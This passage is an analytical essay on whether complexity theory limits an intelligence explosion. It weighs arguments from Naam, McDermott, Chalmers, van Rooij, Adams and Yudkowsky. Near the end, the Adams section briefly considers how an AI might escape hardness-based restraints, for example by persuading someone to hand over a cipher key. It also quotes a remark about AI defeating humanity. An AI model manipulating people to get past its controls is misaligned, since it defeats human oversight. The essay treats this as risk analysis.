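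| Second | 2.83 | 3.46 | 4 |
| Third | 3.36 | 5.08 | 8 |
| Fourth | 3.67 | 6.80 | 16 |
| Fifth | 3.83 | 8.57 | 32 |
| Much later | 4 | Rises by about 2 per round | Doubles every round |

In the third column, each AI reuses the work that went into its own design, so going from level 2 to level 3 takes 9 − 4 = 5 units of work instead of 9. Improvement never stops, but its rate becomes steady. In the last column, each AI is designed from scratch, but the hardware lets it do twice as much work per unit of intelligence as the one before.

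The fixed time per round matters too. With no deadline, a level-2 AI that starts from nothing needs eight units of time to design a level-4 AI. The level-4 AI needs 16 units to design a level-8 AI, which needs 32 to design a level-16 AI. Each doubling takes twice as long as the last, but the levels can keep rising without limit.

### How steep the difficulty has to be

We can extend this to other kinds of difficulty. Suppose that reaching level I takes a total of I^k units of work, that designers keep all earlier work, and that an AI at level I works at a rate proportional to I. The level then rises at a rate proportional to I^(2−k). If the hardware also grows in proportion to I, perhaps because a more capable AI earns money to buy more of it, the rate is proportional to I^(3−k). The table gives the results, with t for time:

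| Total work to reach level I | Fixed hardware | Hardware grows with intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| I | Exponential growth | Faster than exponential |
| I^1.5 | Grows as t² | Faster than exponential |
| I² | Steady growth | Exponential growth |
| I³ | Grows as √t | Steady growth |
| 2^I | Grows roughly as log t | Grows roughly as log t |

Naam's square law can therefore lead to a plateau, a steady climb or exponential growth, depending on assumptions that have nothing to do with complexity theory. Only exponential difficulty gives slow growth in both columns. Naam thinks exponential difficulty is quite possible, because solving the travelling salesman problem exactly and modelling quantum systems are both exponentially hard.

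That comparison treats a level of intelligence as if it were the size of an instance. A travelling salesman problem with 60 cities is clearly larger than one with 30, and there are theorems about how the work grows with the number of cities. But Naam's level measures how much research an AI can do, and there is no theorem about how much work it takes to double that. The first row of the table could be correct even if every problem the AI works on is NP-hard, because the AI might double its research output without solving larger instances of those problems.

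*Why AI may not foom* starts from the optimistic case, in which an AI improves at a rate proportional to the improvements it has already made. This gives exponential growth, but the post notes that the constant of proportionality matters a great deal. A blog post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, compares this growth to a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest, where the balance grows exponentially but takes 70 years to double. *The first AI probably won't be very smart* argues that improvements may not even compound like interest, because an AI that has one good idea for improving itself may not have another the next day, and the easy ideas are found first.

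Naam also gives the real-world example of Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. Those processors then helped to design the next ones. The doubling time for chip performance stayed roughly constant, and he concludes that such feedback doesn't cause a sudden takeoff. This is good evidence against an explosion within days. But a constant doubling time is exponential growth, which occurs in his models only when difficulty is close to linear or something else, such as the number of researchers, also grows.

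In *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014), William Hertling agrees with Naam that there will be no explosion within days or weeks, partly because testing takes time. If an AI has 1,000 ideas for improving itself and needs 12 hours to train and test a new version with each one, trying them all takes 12,000 hours, or 1.4 years. Quicker thinking wouldn't shorten this. Ten times as much hardware would cut it to 50 days, but Hertling assumes that the first such AI already needs 10,000 computers.

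He expects a slower transformation. If computing power keeps doubling every 18 months, an AI that needs 10,000 computers at first will need about 100 ten years later and one ten years after that. By then, 10,000 computers could run 10,000 copies of it. Naam had argued that the first AI smarter than a person would still be far less capable than the tens of thousands of people who made it possible. Even if that is true of one AI, it might not be true of 10,000 copies working together.

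### McDermott's argument from P ≠ NP

The computer scientist Drew McDermott used P ≠ NP more directly in a reply to a 2010 article in which the philosopher David Chalmers defended the possibility of an intelligence explosion. McDermott first pointed out that an endless series of improvements can have a finite total. If the first improvement adds 1 to an AI's level, the next ½, the next ¼, and so on, the total gain never exceeds 2.

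In *The Singularity*, a later reply to his critics, Chalmers answers that he had defined the series so that each generation exceeds the last by at least some fixed amount. If that amount is 0.01, a thousand generations add at least 10. This definition answers McDermott's point about infinite series, but a sequence of machines that satisfies it may not exist. To support the claim that one does, Chalmers uses the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Naam's square law contradicts this thesis. Chalmers had suggested that denying it was the most promising way to resist his argument.

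McDermott also argued that if P ≠ NP, there are no "extendible methods", Chalmers's term for ways of building AI that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who then worked on risks from advanced AI, describe his reasoning in a passage that Muehlhauser posted in a LessWrong discussion, *Anyone have any questions for David Chalmers*. In McDermott's formal version, each step of improvement must yield a program that solves, in polynomial time, every instance of an NP-complete problem up to a certain size, and that size must grow polynomially with the number of steps.

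Suppose step k of improvement yields a program that solves all 3-SAT formulas with up to k² variables. To solve a formula with 10,000 variables, we could carry out 100 steps and run the resulting program. If the steps were also quick, the whole procedure would be a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, which P ≠ NP rules out.

Muehlhauser and Salamon think P ≠ NP is probably true, but they reply that an intelligence explosion doesn't require a method that solves every large 3-SAT formula. People can't do that either, and a program would only have to improve itself until it vastly outperformed them. Muehlhauser says he sent this reply to McDermott, who agreed with it. Another participant objected that McDermott had also questioned whether any existing method is extendible enough, and Muehlhauser accepted that the reply didn't answer everything. Chalmers says his argument needs only enough extendibility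 to get from human-level AI to something slightly better. After that, it relies on the proportionality thesis.

Another critic, Selmer Bringsjord, argued that an ordinary computer could never create a machine that computes things no ordinary computer can, so AI could never become far more intelligent than people. Chalmers answers that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same computational class despite their large differences in intelligence. The same answer applies to the argument from P ≠ NP. If P ≠ NP, neither a mouse nor Einstein can solve every 3-SAT formula in polynomial time, but that shared limit doesn't prevent one from being far more intelligent than the other.

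### Would even a superior AI change much?

Some versions of the argument go further and conclude that AI would have little effect on the world even if it surpassed people. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs the reasoning in eight steps, which amount to the following:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or harder.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the instances are small.
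3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than the others.
4. Solving slightly larger instances brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. An AI that becomes the best agent will therefore have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has small consequences, all AIs together do too.
8. AI will therefore have only small long-term consequences.

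Steps 6 and 8 are conclusions. The essay disputes all the other steps, but it uses a different argument against step 7's assumption that consequences simply add up.

Against the first premise, the essay argues that real tasks rarely require an exact answer in the worst case. An agent can also change the task. For example, a warehouse robot may be worse than a person at navigating, but the owner can put markers on the floor so that it can always determine its location. And people would never attempt some tasks, such as guessing from the pictures alone where millions of photographs were taken.

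Hardness is useful evidence about particular tasks. Engineers learn from it which approaches to abandon, and ciphers are designed to leave an attacker no easy instances. A defender of the argument can cite such cases, but the premise is about most tasks, and nobody has shown that most of what scientists, managers or generals do consists of worst-case instances.

The second premise is false for many NP-complete problems in practice. The essay cites a planning program by the computer scientist Jussi Rintanen that translated a satellite-scheduling problem into a formula with nearly 20 million variables and 70 million clauses. The program found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, without backtracking. Formulas from planning are often huge but easy, so this result doesn't show how long hard instances of the same size would take.

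The third premise can fail even for exhaustive search. A person who checks one assignment every ten seconds gets through 8,640 in a day, enough for 13 variables. A computer that checks a billion a second could handle 46 variables in the same time, more than three times as many. But people have computers too. If an AI and a human team use the same hardware and solver, they can handle the same formulas, and any advantage has to come from choosing a better method or problem.

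The essay quotes Scott Aaronson on why such an advantage could be enough. To defeat humanity, robots would need only imperfect heuristics, or rules of thumb, that were better than the imperfect ones people inherited from a billion years of evolution. They wouldn't need to solve every NP problem in polynomial time. Human safety therefore doesn't follow from P ≠ NP, though Aaronson's point doesn't settle how much better than ours heuristics can get. He adds that a proof of P = NP wouldn't guarantee an uprising.

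The seventh premise leaves out the effect of having many workers. The essay considers emulations, computer simulations of particular human brains. An emulation might be no better than the original person at any task, but its owner could copy it onto as much hardware as was available. A Go program can be copied in almost no time, whereas training a human champion takes fifteen years or more. A billion workers of ordinary ability would transform an economy even if none of them could solve larger instances of any problem than people already can.

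### What a small advantage is worth

The fourth and fifth premises are about practical value, which complexity theory doesn't measure. A small gain in solvable size can be worth a great deal when people compete. Suppose two teams use exhaustive search to compete for a $1 million prize, which goes to whoever solves the largest formula by a deadline. One can handle 60 variables and the other 59, so the second team gets nothing. If the second team quadruples its computing power, it can handle 61 variables, an increase of only 3.4 per cent, and it wins the $1 million.

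The total prize is no larger than before, and the first team can respond by quadrupling its own computing power. A small advantage in a contest is therefore valuable to whoever holds it, but it doesn't necessarily make anyone better off overall. Such an advantage matters for an AI that competes with people for money or influence, because the AI only needs to stay ahead of them.

Small advantages can also compound. At 7 per cent interest, $1,000 grows to about $29,500 in 50 years. At 8 per cent it grows to about $46,900, or 59 per cent more. Repetition has a similar effect in games. According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the ratings of the chess program Komodo in 2016 and Magnus Carlsen at his peak imply that Komodo would win about 94 per cent of their games and 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. The 94 per cent is strictly an expected score, which counts each draw as half a win. A player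 who wins only 55 per cent of games, with no draws, would win about 84 per cent of 101-game matches.

The last fraction of a per cent of improvement is often worth very little. If a delivery firm spends $10 million a year on driving and its routes are at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible, the shortest routes would save it at most $5,000 a year, which might not cover the cost of finding them.

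The essay also uses animal brains to argue that diminishing returns can still have large consequences. A house mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a person 86 billion. A cat doesn't seem eleven times as intelligent as a mouse, and each additional neuron probably adds less than the one before. Yet people have reshaped the planet and visited the moon. The comparison is suggestive, but neuron count is a crude measure of intelligence, since elephants have about three times as many neurons as people. Much of human power also comes from language and accumulated knowledge, so we can't attribute it all to having more neurons.

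### Is learning human-like intelligence intractable?

In 2024, Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that no feasible method can produce human-like intelligence by learning from data. They imagined an engineer with unlimited access to examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She must find a program, no longer than some limit, that chooses an acceptable behaviour at least slightly more often than random guessing would. They argued that even this is intractable under standard assumptions in complexity theory.

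Their proof relies on the problem of distinguishing two cases, given examples of questions with yes-or-no answers. In the first case, some short program predicts every answer. In the second, no short program does noticeably better than chance. Shuichi Hirahara had shown that this problem is NP-hard, using reductions that make random choices. A fast learning method would solve it. We could run the method on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program did noticeably better than chance, we would be in the first case.

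In a rebuttal published the same year, Michael Guerzhoy argued that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the examples. Hirahara's theorem concerns learners that must cope with any examples a short program could produce, including ones as disordered as the output of a good cipher. Human behaviour is one particular source of examples, and the proof does not show that it is among the hard ones. To repair the proof, somebody would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the biases of actual learning systems, which find some patterns much more easily than others.

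The rebuttal seems correct. If the argument were applied to photographs of cats and dogs instead of human behaviour, it would show that no feasible method can learn to tell them apart even slightly better than chance, yet ordinary programs have done this for years. The theorem does rule out an efficient method that learns everything a short program can do, assuming that NP-complete problems have no fast randomised algorithms. People can't do that either, so the theorem doesn't separate human intelligence from artificial intelligence.

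### Adams's case for hardness as a safeguard

The most recent general version of this argument is the Pebblebed essay by Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013. Adams argues that hard problems would limit any mind. He also objects that "intelligence", unlike "hardness", has no technical definition, so nobody can prove theorems about it or calculate its limits. He says discussions of superintelligence usually assume godlike powers of computation and then ask how the machine would use them in the physical world.

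He concludes that engineers who want to restrain AI systems should base the restraints on computationally hard problems, as cryptographers do. He also concludes that drastic measures, such as a worldwide ban on AI research, need a foundation at least as rigorous as complexity theory.

Adams is right that a superintelligence couldn't compute whatever it liked. He expects hard problems to constrain AI systems much as they constrain people, but AI systems could face those constraints and still be far more capable than people. Restraints based on hard problems are useful in fewer cases than he suggests, because they work only if the AI has to solve the hard problem to escape. An AI that can't break a cipher might persuade someone to give it the key. His demand for rigour also applies to reassurances about AI, since nobody can prove that the limits of intelligence are low enough to be safe if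 nobody can calculate them.

### What would have to be measured instead

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, treats the whole question of an intelligence explosion as one about returns on cognitive reinvestment. He asks whether an AI that uses each improvement in its thinking to look for further improvements would keep finding them at a useful rate.

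Small differences in the returns to self-improvement can have large effects, as a simple chain reaction shows. Suppose each improvement leads to further improvements that together are r times as large. If r is 0.5, an initial improvement of 1 leads to a total of 2. If r is 0.9, the total is 10, and if it is 0.99, the total is 100. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit until something else changes. An AI's developers could see little sign of an explosion at 0.9 and then face one after a modest increase in r. In reality r would vary, rising as the AI became more capable and falling as it used up the easy ideas.

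Nobody can calculate r from the complexity class of a problem, so Yudkowsky looks for evidence in human evolution. Human brains are more than three times as large as those of chimpanzees, and the difference evolved within several million years. He argues that if each increase in intelligence had required far more natural selection than the last, our ancestors' intelligence would not have increased so quickly. This evidence is indirect, because natural selection may have favoured intelligence more strongly once people had language and tools, and because engineers don't work the way evolution does.

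Computer chips provide better data, which partly support both sides. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Ideas had become much harder to find, as the sceptics would expect, but the industry kept doubling the number of transistors roughly every two years by hiring more researchers.

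AI systems that do research could change this pattern, because better chips would let companies run more of them. To predict the result, we would need to know how much more research it takes to double an AI's research ability, how much that doubling speeds up the next round of research, and how much of the work can't be sped up. If experiments take up half of a project's time and run no faster than before, even an AI that thought infinitely fast would only double the pace.
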